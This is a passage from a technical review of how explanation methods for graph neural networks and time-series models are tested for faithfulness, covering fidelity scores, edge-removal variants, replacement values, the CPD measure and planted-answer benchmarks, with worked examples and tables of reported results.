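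Small changes also miss some effects. With a two-edge explanation, 81% of the random draws delete neither edge and so test nothing. If either edge alone is enough to sustain the prediction, the output changes only when both are deleted, which happens in 1% of draws. Ordinary fidelity-plus removes both edges and would detect the effect.

### Fine-tuning on incomplete inputs

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines the previous two ideas. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their elements masked at random. It then tests an explanation by removing a random half of it from the copy's input, but never more than 10% of the whole input. Because the training masks are random, they do not depend on any explainer and cannot leak its choices. One fine-tuned copy works for all explainers, whereas GInX-Eval needs new models for each.

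The main experiments used images, text and time series, and none involved graph networks. In one, a recurrent network detected boiler faults from 20 sensor channels. Hiding a random 10% of the readings lowered its accuracy from 80% to 62%, which shows that removal can badly disturb a time-series model. After fine-tuning, hiding 10% lowered accuracy only from 77% to 73%.

The researchers then used each score to rank explanations with known amounts of added noise. For fidelity-minus, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for the ordinary score, 0.53 for Robust Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

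Fine-tuning worked less well for a convolutional network, which still fell from 86% to 64% on the same boiler data. F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned copy of the model rather than the model itself, and the copy's predictions differ more from the original's when a larger share of inputs is hidden during fine-tuning.

F-Fidelity partly helps determine how large an explanation should be. Under certain assumptions, its fidelity-plus rises until the explanation contains all of the most influential elements and eventually falls as weaker ones are added, so the peak indicates the right size. One assumption is that the explainer ranks the elements correctly, but the tester is usually trying to find out whether it does.

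A simple way to check whether any remedy is needed is to hide 5% or 10% of the input at random and measure how much accuracy falls. For a recurrent text classifier, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, and ordinary fidelity worked about as well as the newer scores.

### Two ways to remove an edge

Di Mauro and colleagues show that "removing an edge" has at least two meanings in many graph networks, although all of these scores are defined as if it had only one. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as averages and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge and all the weights but sets the edge's message to zero.

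In the four-series forecaster (A = 2, B = 6, C = 3 and D = 0), the original forecast for A is 2.5.

| Edge removed | Forecast after structural deletion | Change | Forecast after message suppression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −1 |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3.25 | +0.75 | 2.5 | 0 |

Structural deletion averages over the two remaining neighbours, while message suppression still divides by three. Suppressing B's message, for example, leaves a sum of 3, which gives a mean of 1 and a forecast of 1.5.

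Under structural deletion, C has no effect and D has as much effect as B, but under message suppression, D has no effect and C has the second-largest effect. An explainer that ranked C above D would therefore pass the message suppression test and fail the structural deletion test on the same model and input.

Fidelity-minus also depends on the removal method. Structural deletion of B and D leaves the forecast at 2.5, so C alone looks perfectly sufficient, but suppressing their messages instead lowers the forecast to 1.5.

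Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two removals always give the same result if every layer meets two conditions and the output depends only on the final node states. First, adding a message of zero must not change the combined message. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator. Second, removing an edge must not change the weights of the remaining edges.

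The proof goes layer by layer. Both versions start with the same node features and therefore the same messages. Under the first condition, the suppressed messages add nothing, and under the second, the remaining messages keep their weights. Both versions therefore pass identical node states to the next layer.

A graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets both conditions because each node adds up its neighbours' messages without weighting them. A GCN fails the second because it scales each message according to how many edges the sending and receiving nodes have. GATv2, a graph attention network, also fails the second because the attention weights on the edges into each node must add up to 1, so removing one edge raises the weights of the others.

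In a layer that sums weighted messages, all of the initial disagreement comes from the surviving edges. The forecaster's mean is such a sum, with a weight of 1/3 per neighbour. Deleting C raises the weights of B and D from 1/3 to 1/2. This adds (1/2 − 1/3) × (6 + 0) = 1 to the mean and 0.5 to the forecast, which accounts for the difference between 2.0 and 2.5 in the table.

Which removal is correct depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know what the model would forecast with D's failed sensor disconnected needs structural deletion, which gives 3.25. Message suppression measures what D's reading added to the existing calculation.

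The same choice arises in spatiotemporal networks that normalize their adjacency matrix. Setting an entry to zero is structural deletion if done before normalization and message suppression if done afterwards, and the two can give different results. In networks that learn the matrix and keep each series' k strongest links, the tester can also remove a link before that selection, in which case the next strongest link takes its place.

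Software that sets an edge's weight to zero may also fail to remove the edge. Amara and colleagues compared this method with deleting edges, and after retraining, accuracy fell about ten times as much with deletion. One of their two models adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's state instead of multiplying the state by it, so the neighbour's state still gets through when the weight is zero.

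### Crossing the two removals

Explainers also remove edges while they build a ranking, so the choice of how to remove them arises both there and in the test. Di Mauro and colleagues used edge Integrated Gradients to build two rankings for each graph, one with gates on the edges (structural) and one with gates on the messages, and tested each ranking under both kinds of removal. They removed the top 10% of the edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how far the predicted class's logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) fell. A ranking's fidelity is the area under the curve of this drop against the share of edges removed.

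Write F_SM for the fidelity of the structural ranking when the test uses message suppression, and likewise for the other three pairs. The comparison then uses

C_S = F_SS − F_MS

C_M = F_MM − F_SM

D = C_S + C_M

C_S is the structural ranking's lead over the message ranking when the test uses structural deletion, and C_M is the message ranking's lead over the structural ranking when the test uses message suppression. D would be zero if the comparison between the two rankings did not depend on the test. For a GCN trained on the BACE molecule dataset, C_S was 0.484 and C_M was 0.353, so each ranking scored higher under the type of removal used to build it.

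The experiment covered 22 combinations of nine datasets and three architectures. The researchers trained 40 models per combination, using 10 random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The nine GIN combinations served as controls, since the proof predicts no difference for them. The largest gap in their logits was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error. The researchers excluded two other combinations because the classifiers had learned almost nothing, which left eight with GCN and three with GATv2.

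| Finding, measured on the logit | Combinations, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The comparison of the two Integrated Gradients rankings depends on the removal used | 10 |
| Each Integrated Gradients ranking does better under the removal it was built with | 9 |
| A fixed GNNExplainer ranking scores differently under the two removals | 7 |
| Each of two GNNExplainer rankings does better under the removal it was built with | 4 |

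In each of the 10 combinations in the first row, the effect had the same direction for all ten random seeds. The exception was a GCN on graphs with planted shapes, where the estimate was positive for two-layer models and negative for deeper ones. In another combination, the message ranking did better under both removals, but by a much smaller margin under structural deletion.

The results for Integrated Gradients are strong, and the controls make a programming error an unlikely explanation. The GNNExplainer results are exploratory. All the models classify static graphs, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the counts do not measure how often a forecaster or an ECG classifier would be affected. The proof is more general because it concerns the message-passing step, which spatiotemporal networks also use.

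### Different answers from the same explainer

GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so running it again can produce a different ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph, with 100 rounds of optimization per run. The rankings for the same model and graph were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, they tried up to 1,600 rounds and found no point at which the rankings reliably settled.

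A fidelity score from a single run is therefore only one of a range of possible scores. If the same happened with an ECG model, two hospitals could run the same software on the same recording and show their cardiologists different leads. Repeating the run and reporting how much the rankings agree would reveal this instability. Agreement would not prove that the explanation was faithful, since every run could share the same bias. Edge Integrated Gradients avoids this instability because it has no random start.

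Self-explaining networks give inconsistent scores when they receive their own explanations as input. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes this to the masked edges, which change the messages around other edges and so alter the scores. GNNExplainer's inconsistency has a different cause, since its scores differ even when neither the model nor the graph has changed.

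### What a test has to report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that every fidelity result state the removal used, the output measured, the target and the unit removed. If the purpose of the test does not determine which removal to use, they recommend running both.

The choice of output matters because a logit and a probability can change differently. On one artificial dataset, a fixed GNNExplainer ranking scored higher under message suppression than under structural deletion when the score used the logit, and lower when it used the probability. The same study also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX on a set of molecules. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class 7 percentage points more often than removing SubgraphX's, but the effect on the logit did not clearly differ. For a forecast, researchers should also report whether the score keeps the sign of a change. Deleting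 D raises the forecast by 0.75, which gives a fidelity-plus of −0.75 with the sign and 0.75 without it.

The target is the class or value whose score the test tracks. Di Mauro and colleagues fix it as the class that the model predicted for the intact graph. Many fidelity formulas use the true class instead. This can reverse the result when the model is wrong, which is often when an investigator most wants an explanation. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm that stops when the explanation is removed. The explanation correctly identified what set off the alarm, but the version of fidelity-plus that counts correct predictions gives it 0 − 1 = −1, the worst possible score.

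A test can remove a node, an edge or one direction of an edge. Most graph networks store an undirected edge as two directed ones, so removing one leaves the other in place. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, each Integrated Gradients ranking did better under its own removal in all 11 combinations, up from nine.

The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more. On one artificial dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found that SubgraphX had the lowest unfaithfulness of all the methods when the explanation was a set of nodes (0.254, compared with 0.579 for random nodes). When the explanation was a set of edges, SubgraphX did worse than random edges (0.548 compared with 0.419).

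## Tests that alter time steps

Testers usually can't remove a time step from a look-back window the way they can remove an edge from a graph. A network built for 12 readings per series needs all 12. Recurrent encoders do accept shorter windows, but dropping the 8:05 reading makes the 8:00 and 8:10 readings adjacent, so a gradual rise in traffic looks sudden. Testers therefore keep the step and choose a value to replace the original reading.

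### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a series stays at 10 throughout the window, the dataset average is 4, and the model outputs the last value. An explainer correctly names the last step as the only one that matters. To test this, we overwrite that step and measure how much the output changes.

| Replacement | New value | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |
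| Mean of the dataset | 4 | 6 |
| Mean of this series | 10 | 0 |
| Previous value | 10 | 0 |
| Value generated from the rest of the series | About 10 | About 0 |

The explanation is equally correct in every row, yet it gets the best possible score in some and the worst in others. Replacing the last reading with zero tests whether the output depends on the level of that reading. Replacing it with the previous reading tests whether it added anything to the previous one, which it doesn't in a constant series.

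Realistic replacements keep the input close to the training data but tend to restore the information the tester wanted to remove, as happens when a tester fills in one ECG lead from the others. Zeros and noise remove more information but risk making the input out-of-distribution. The boiler experiment of Zheng and colleagues showed how large this risk can be for time series.

### A comparison of 23 replacements

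Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, tested how much the choice of replacement values matters for time-series classifiers without a graph. They used five datasets with one series per example: two of engine recordings with and without a fault symptom, two of fetal ECGs, and Wafer, an anomaly-detection task. For each dataset, they trained 30 models of each of five architectures and kept the best five. They then tested 12 attribution methods, including a random one, with 23 ways of replacing values.

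Their test divides a series into short regions and overwrites them one after another until half of the series has been replaced. It runs twice, starting once with the most relevant region and once with the least relevant. If the attribution is faithful and the replacement suitable, the predicted probability should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. If it falls quickly in both, the replacement has probably pushed the input out of distribution. In a test that replaces only the most relevant regions, that fall would look like evidence of a faithful attribution.

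Two numbers summarize the curves. The Decaying Degradation Score measures how far apart they are:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the probabilities at point i when the least and the most relevant regions, respectively, are altered first, and n is the number of points. The cubic weight makes early differences count most. With 20 points, it falls from 1 at the first point to 0.17 at the tenth. The researchers divide the result by its maximum so that it lies between −1 and 1. The Perturbation Effect Size (PES) measures consistency. It is the share of examples with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one.

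The Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of the DDS and PES, or zero if the two scores have different signs. A method with a DDS of 0.3 that separates the regions correctly in 90% of examples and reverses them in 10% has a PES of 0.8 and a CMI of 0.44. Because the CMI uses absolute values, a method that consistently ranks the regions backwards can also get a high score. Šimić and colleagues accept this because a user could reverse such a ranking, but the user would have to check the sign of the DDS to know to do so.

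As a check, they computed the index for an untrained network, which has learned nothing to explain. No combination scored above 0.006, compared with a best score of 0.45 for the trained network.

Zero, the mean of the series and a Laplace filter all did well as replacements across most datasets and architectures. The filter replaces each value with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the value itself. This gives zero wherever the series follows a straight line, so it removes the level and the trend but keeps sharp changes. On several datasets, zero and the series mean had identical scores, presumably because the series were already centred on zero. Smoothing was the worst choice, doing no better on average than two deliberately bad replacements that set values to 100 times the largest in the series.

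These averages hide large differences between datasets, architectures and region sizes. For ResNet, a convolutional network, the best replacement was linear interpolation on one engine dataset and the mean of the region on the other, noisier one. On one of the ECG datasets, copies of the stretch just before the gap worked best for ResNet, while zeros worked best for another convolutional network with similar accuracy. On the first engine dataset, copying neighbouring stretches was among the best choices when a region covered 2.5% of the series, but its index fell by about 0.32 when a region covered 10%.

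The right replacement depends partly on what the model learned, since two accurate models of the same data can require different ones. Šimić and colleagues conclude that a generator trained only on the data may also fail to produce suitable values, although they did not test one. They recommend using several replacements and weighting the ranking of attribution methods from each by the square of the highest CMI any method achieved with it. In their example, the best method scores 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series mean, so the ranking from noise gets about 1% of the weight.

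This weighting assumes that at least one of the attribution methods is roughly right. If all of them missed what the model relied on, a replacement that removed exactly that information would score poorly and lose its influence on the result.

The best replacement also differed between classes in the same dataset. For example, a detector might report whether a recording contains a spike. Flattening the right region can remove a spike, but flattening part of a recording that has no spike can't create one, so altering the region identified by even a perfect explanation of "no spike" would have little effect on the output. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) examined such differences in simple artificial series where the informative features were known. Scores based on altering the input disagreed with scores based on the known features,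 and only the first kind is available for most real data.

### Which attribution methods ranked highest

The table lists average ranks (1 is best) from Šimić and colleagues for some of the ten methods that work with every architecture. Feature ablation overwrites one value at a time and records the change in output. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered inputs.

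| Method | Inception | ResNet | LSTM | Multilayer perceptron | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Saliency | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Random scores | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Grad-CAM was run only on the two convolutional networks, where it did about as well as feature ablation. DeepLIFT ranked near the top for ResNet but near the bottom for the vision transformer, so a method's good result on one architecture is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

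Feature ablation has a built-in advantage because it is a small version of the test. The researchers ran it with the default settings of the Captum software library, which replaces values with zeros, and zero was also one of the replacements that carried the most weight in the test. Di Mauro and colleagues found the same kind of advantage when edge rankings were tested with the removal method used to build them. This advantage probably doesn't fully explain feature ablation's lead here. For ResNet on the first engine dataset, feature ablation also led clearly when the test filled the gap by repeating the last value before it, with an index of 0.45 against 0.34 for DeepLIFT.

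The researchers then applied the method to Epilepsy, a multivariate dataset from an accelerometer worn on the right hand, with one series for each of three axes. The classifier distinguishes seizures from walking, running and sawing. The researchers divided each axis into regions separately and ranked the regions of all three axes together. They used nine attribution methods and five replacements, and found zero and strong random noise to be the most suitable replacements.

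Input × gradient, which multiplies each reading by the gradient at that reading, ranked first, and DeepLIFT ranked second. Feature ablation, which ranked first on single series, ranked below both. Saliency had an average rank of 5.0 and KernelSHAP 6.9. Input × gradient attributed seizures mostly to rapid changes along the y-axis and sawing to rapid changes along the x-axis.

This is one small example with three channels and no graph, and ranking first among nine methods doesn't show that a method is accurate. The top-ranked method also uses the same baseline as the test, which is zero. In a linear model, multiplying a reading by its gradient gives exactly the change in output when a zero replaces that reading. A hospital explaining a network on 19 EEG channels would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

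### Contributions that cancel

Overwriting several time steps at once can hide their effects, because opposite contributions cancel. Suppose four steps contribute +5, −5, +2 and +1 to a model's output. An explainer that correctly ranks the first two highest fails the usual test, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. An explainer that ranks the other two highest scores better, because removing them changes the output by 3.

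Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has distorted comparisons of time-series explainers. They propose removing points one at a time, without putting earlier ones back, and adding up the size of every change. The Cumulative Prediction Difference is

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where xₖ is the input after the k highest-ranked points are gone, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, the correct ranking now scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the other scores 2 + 1 = 3. A companion measure, Cumulative Prediction Preservation, starts with the lowest-ranked points, so a low score is better.

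Keeping removed points out while removing the next ones also helps with redundant readings. In the forecaster whose encoder keeps the larger of two identical readings from B, removing the first changes nothing, and then removing the second lowers the forecast by 1. The drops sum to 1, but they would sum to 0 if the test restored each reading before removing the next.

Jang and colleagues compared the old and new kinds of test on a recurrent network, again without a graph, that predicts deaths from intensive-care records. Extrmask and TimeX++ in the table are recent explainers designed for time series.

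| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% of points together (lower is better) | CPD over 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same attributions. Sorting them by sign, with the points that most raise the predicted probability first, moves the method from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it on the older test. That test therefore measures, in large part, whether the selected points push the prediction in the same direction.

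Removing points together can still be appropriate. A doctor who asks which readings support a prediction of death wants the ones that raise its probability, so the signed ranking is the right one to test. CPD is the better measure if the question is which readings affected the output at all, because readings that lowered the probability also count.

A similar problem may have affected the study by Šimić and colleagues. They score a region by the mean relevance of its time steps, so a region with two steps of relevance +5 and −5 gets a score of zero before the test starts. Their ranking also seems to favour methods with signed scores, because the two curves diverge further when the regions that lower a probability are removed first. Saliency can't benefit from this because it uses only the size of the gradient.

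Jang and colleagues warn that an explainer could inflate CPD by alternating between removing points with positive and negative contributions. Suppose that an output must stay between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5, and that two points contribute +0.5 each and two contribute −0.5 each. Removing both positive points first takes the output from 0.5 to 0, where it stays until the last removal brings it back to 0.5, for a CPD of 1. Alternating moves the output between 0.5 and 0 four times, for a CPD of 2, even though all four points are equally important in both cases. The researchers therefore rule out using signs to order the points.

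The sum also counts every fluctuation, including those caused by altered inputs being unlike the model's training data. Researchers must still choose replacement values, and their choice can affect the score. With 10% of the intensive-care readings masked, Integrated Gradients scored 0.549 when zeros replaced them and 0.243 when averages did.

The TIMING method is a version of Integrated Gradients for time series. The ordinary version, with a baseline of zero, shrinks all the readings in proportion. If an alarm depends on whether the last reading is higher than the one before it, shrinking both leaves the higher one higher, and the path reveals little about what happens when the rise disappears. TIMING shrinks only some randomly chosen stretches and keeps the rest at their true values:

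input on the path = α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

M contains 1 for the readings to shrink and 0 for those to keep, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and α runs from 0 to 1. The method averages the attributions over many random choices of M. Shrinking only some of the readings keeps the altered inputs closer to real ones, but the method no longer satisfies completeness.

With zeros as replacements, TIMING beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on all six real datasets, by 1% to 110%. The largest gain was on the boiler data and the smallest on Freezer, a dataset with a single series. With averages instead of zeros, TIMING lost its lead on the intensive-care data and tied with GradSHAP, another gradient-based method, at 0.250.

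Integrated Gradients did well in both studies, but the results for removing one reading at a time conflict sharply. Feature ablation was the best method overall in Šimić and colleagues' study, while feature occlusion, a very similar method, scored only 0.016 on CPD for the intensive-care model. The data, models and measures all differ, so neither result refutes the other, but developers can't assume that a ranking from one study holds for their own network.

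### Altering a snapshot

These networks have no edges. In a snapshot model, each time step contains a graph as well as readings, so a tester can alter the readings, the edges or both.

A recurrent layer still updates its state when a snapshot is replaced with an empty one, so the result can differ from skipping that time step. Suppose that the layer keeps 75% of its old state and takes 25% from the current snapshot, and that its old state is 0.8. If the empty snapshot contributes 0, the new state is 0.6, whereas skipping the update leaves it at 0.8. Hu and colleagues instead use an average snapshot in DGPExplainer, which moves the state towards what is typical of the dataset.

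Altering the readings can also change the graph's edges. Kotoge and colleagues' seizure detector computes its edges from correlations within each segment. If a tester flattens one electrode's signal in a segment and recomputes the graph, that electrode loses its correlations with the others, so the change in output reflects both the missing signal and the missing edges. Keeping the original edges isolates the effect of the signal, but the model then receives a graph that doesn't match the readings. Both tests are legitimate, but a result is hard to interpret unless the tester states which one they used.

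Dileo, Zignani and Gaito (2025) evaluate explainers for snapshot models in *Evaluating Explainability Techniques on Discrete-Time Graph Neural Networks*. They propose training and evaluation settings that reflect how snapshot data change over time, measures for the temporal side of explanations, and a set of baselines. They compare explainers by the trade-off between fidelity, speed and readability. Considering all three together makes sense because temporal explanations can become very long. An explainer that returns a separate graph for each interval could score well on fidelity and still give a traffic engineer dozens of graphs to read for a single day.

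### Fidelity when the output is a forecast

The tests above rely on class probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Šimić and colleagues give this as the reason their method does not yet work for regression. A forecasting model returns a number for each series at each horizon (the number of steps ahead), so there is no predicted class to change.

One could create classes with a threshold, for instance by calling a road congested when its forecast speed is below 50 km/h. But then a change from 51 to 49 counts as a complete success for the explanation, while a change from 90 to 55 counts as nothing. It is better to measure the size of the change. For series i at horizon h, a workable score is

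change(i, h) = |original forecast − forecast on the altered input| / s(i, h)

where s(i, h) is the model's typical error for that series and horizon. If the altered input lacks the explanation, this is a form of fidelity-plus, and if it contains only the explanation, it is a form of fidelity-minus. The comparison is with the original forecast, not the true value.

Dividing by s makes different series comparable. Suppose removing an explanation shifts the forecasts for two roads by 6 km/h each. If the model's typical error is 3 km/h on the first road and 12 km/h on the second, the shift is twice the typical error on the first road and half the typical error on the second. Without the division, the most volatile series would dominate any average. A stock priced at 500, for example, would count far more than one priced at 5.

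The tester also has to say which forecast the explanation is for. The solar network of Verdone and colleagues produces 24 hourly forecasts for each of 31 plants, or 744 numbers, and the readings that matter for noon at one plant may not matter for the evening at another. If the tester averages signed changes over horizons, they can again cancel out. Suppose removing B's latest reading changes the next three forecasts for A from 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 to 1.5, 2.6 and 3.7. The average change is 0, although two of the three forecasts moved by 1. Averaging the absolute changes gives 0.67. Reporting each horizon separately is more informative, because it shows that the reading raises the first forecast and lowers the third.

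CPD is easy to adapt to forecasting because it only adds up changes and needs no upper limit. The tester can replace the difference in probabilities with the scaled change in one chosen forecast. The two-curve test of Šimić and colleagues needs more adjustment because a forecast can change by any amount, so the distance between the curves has no fixed maximum.

One remedy is to divide each change by the total change from replacing everything. In the four-series forecaster, the forecast is 2.5 with all messages and 1 with none. Keeping only B's message gives 2, so B accounts for two thirds of the difference. This share is easy to understand, but it fails when large contributions cancel. If B's message adds 5 to a forecast and D's subtracts 5, the forecast is the same with both messages as with neither, so computing the share means dividing by zero. The absolute change, in units of the model's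 typical error, still works in that case.

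## Tests with a known answer and random controls

Removal tests don't require a known correct explanation, but a bad score can come from either a wrong explanation or the model's arbitrary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by building cases where they know what the explainer should find, or know that an explanation is false. They can also check whether an explainer does better than chance.

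### Simulated infections

Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi (2026), in *Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory*, test a new explainer for snapshot models on simulated infections, where they know which nodes caught the infection and when. Koopman theory describes a nonlinear system with a linear rule, but needs many more variables to do so, possibly infinitely many. The explainer applies an approximate version of this linear description to the network's internal state.

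After each time step, that state is a vector hₜ. The method compresses the vectors and then finds the matrix C that best predicts each one from the one before:

hₜ₊₁ ≈ C hₜ

This procedure is called dynamic mode decomposition. The modes of C are directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks the state by some factor. The component of the state along a mode soon fades if the factor is well below 1 and persists if it is close to 1. The method picks a persistent mode and follows s(t), the component of the state along it. The importance of a time step is the size of the change in s(t) at that step. For example, if s(t) runs 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, the third step is important. The linear rule alone would have kept s(t) almost constant, so something in the input probably caused the jump.

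A node's importance is the distance between its final component and the average over all nodes. For edges, the researchers use a second technique, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which writes each node's next state as a sum of a few products, such as the node's state times a neighbour's state. An edge is important if the product of its two nodes' states has a large coefficient.

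The infections spread over five real networks, including Facebook activity, face-to-face contacts and co-authorship. An infected node can infect its neighbours and never recovers. Half of the sequences show such an infection, and in the other half the researchers randomly shuffled the infected nodes at every step. Three interleaved neural networks learned to tell the two kinds apart, with average accuracies between 85% and 99%.

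The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding the steps at which infections occurred. Each cell lists the Koopman-based method's score first and saliency's second.

| Network | Facebook | Infectious | DBLP | Highschool | Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRN | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.19 | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.37 |
| DCRNN | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
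| Graph WaveNet | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.55 |

The new method has the higher average in eight of the fifteen cases and saliency in seven. Both usually beat an explainer that marks every step, which scored below 0.05 in all cases but one. The comparison favours the new method, however, because Guerra and colleagues searched for the threshold, smoothing window and mode that gave it the best F1 score, while saliency had one fixed type of threshold. A hospital could not tune the settings this way because it would have no correct answers to compare against.

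The new method was better than saliency at finding infected nodes, as measured by AUC, the probability that a random infected node gets a higher score than a random uninfected one. Its AUC was higher in eleven cases, lower in three and equal in one. But some of saliency's AUCs were far below the chance level of 0.5. For Graph WaveNet on the Facebook data, saliency had an AUC of 0.15 and the new method 0.83. Reversing saliency's ranking would give 0.85. Saliency measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a node's label. The network may react more to changes in healthy nodes, in which case saliency measured the reaction correctly even though it ranked infected nodes low.

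Unlike most post-hoc explainers, the method also affected the choice of model. Graph WaveNet's convolutions shorten the sequence of internal states, and the researchers gave up some accuracy to keep it long enough to analyse.

### When the model uses another cue

A faithful explainer can score low in such a test because the model may have ignored the planted cause. In the infection data, nodes never recover in the real sequences but appear to recover very often in the shuffled ones. A network could classify every sequence by looking for recoveries, without using the transmissions. A faithful explanation would then point to the recoveries or their absence, and would score badly against the list of transmissions.

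A high score can also mislead. The Koopman-based method examines the network's internal states, which may contain information about an infection that the classifier does not use. Guerra and colleagues found that the sum of their node scores followed the number of infected nodes, and inferred that the network had learned to count them. Shuffling does not change that number, so although the method found the count in the network, the count alone could not have separated the two classes.

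Without a known answer, it is even harder to tell what went wrong. On recordings of human movement, the explanation for "throw an object" highlighted mainly the arm that stayed still. The network may have used that arm, for instance to rule out movements that need both arms, or the explainer may have been wrong.

Static graphs raise the same problem. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, trained a graph isomorphism network to 99.6% accuracy on BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset in which each graph contains a planted shape, either a house or a ring. They measured the overlap between the explanation and the planted shape as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. Integrated Gradients scored 0.50, sampled Shapley values 0.41 and GNNExplainer 0.25. Returning the whole graph would score 0.20, because 5 of its 25 nodes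 are in the shape.

GNNExplainer did little better than that, but the network may be part of the reason. It could recognize only houses and label everything else a ring, in which case no part of the ring would have driven the prediction. Testers can check for this by altering only the planted shape. If the prediction for a ring doesn't change when they break the ring, the dataset's "correct" explanation is wrong for this model. They can also use a model whose formula they know, like the four-series forecaster, so that the correct explanation comes from the model instead of the data.

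Planted tests also exist for event models. Xiong and colleagues use a simulated infection network and groups of attackers hidden in a social network, and measure how many of the top-ranked features belong to the planted pattern. They point out that T-GNNExplainer and TempME ignore how events change the nodes' memories. These methods would therefore miss a planted cause that affected the prediction only through memory.

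### Known faults in industrial plants

Industrial sensor data provide a different kind of known answer, because engineers often know which part of a plant failed and how the parts connect. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) introduced the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) for such data. Deng and Hooi present its attention weights as explanations that let users deduce the root cause of an anomaly.

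GDN learns a vector vᵢ for each sensor and links the sensor to those with the most similar vectors. It then forecasts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of that sensor and its neighbours. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) describes the anomaly score at each time step as the largest gap between forecast and observation at any one sensor. An engineer can therefore see which sensor set off the alarm and then look at its neighbours with the highest attention weights.

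The formula for these weights limits what the engineer can learn from them. According to *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* (2021), the weight of neighbour j for sensor i is

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( LeakyReLU( aᵀ[gᵢ ‖ gⱼ] ) )

where gᵢ combines the sensor's learned vector with its transformed readings, ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and a is a learned vector. The product splits into one term for sensor i and one for neighbour j. The term for i is the same for all of its neighbours, and neither LeakyReLU nor softmax changes their order, so the ranking depends only on the neighbours. If two sensors have the same neighbours, they must rank them identically in any given window, even if one sensor has failed and the other works normally.

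Deng and Hooi tested GDN on two real datasets with labelled anomalies. Such labels are useful for checking detection, but *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports mislabelled anomalies and distribution shifts in two benchmarks, including SWaT, which comes from a scaled-down water treatment plant. Even a perfect label gives only the time or place of a fault in the plant, and a faithful explanation of the detector might name something else.

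In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues compared attention weights with the physical connections in a simulated chemical plant. They trained a network on fault-free data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation, to reconstruct 35 of the plant's variables. From process knowledge, they listed 22 pairs of variables that are physically connected, such as the liquid level in a vessel and the valve that drains it. They then ranked all pairs by attention weight and, for comparison, by correlation.

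| Top-ranked pairs examined | Physical pairs found by attention | Physical pairs found by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 |

The 35 variables form 595 pairs, of which 22 are physical, so a random ranking would place about one physical pair in the top 30 and two in the top 50. Neither attention nor four other configurations of the network did better. The network could still detect faults, giving a random faulty window a higher anomaly score than a random normal one 77% of the time.

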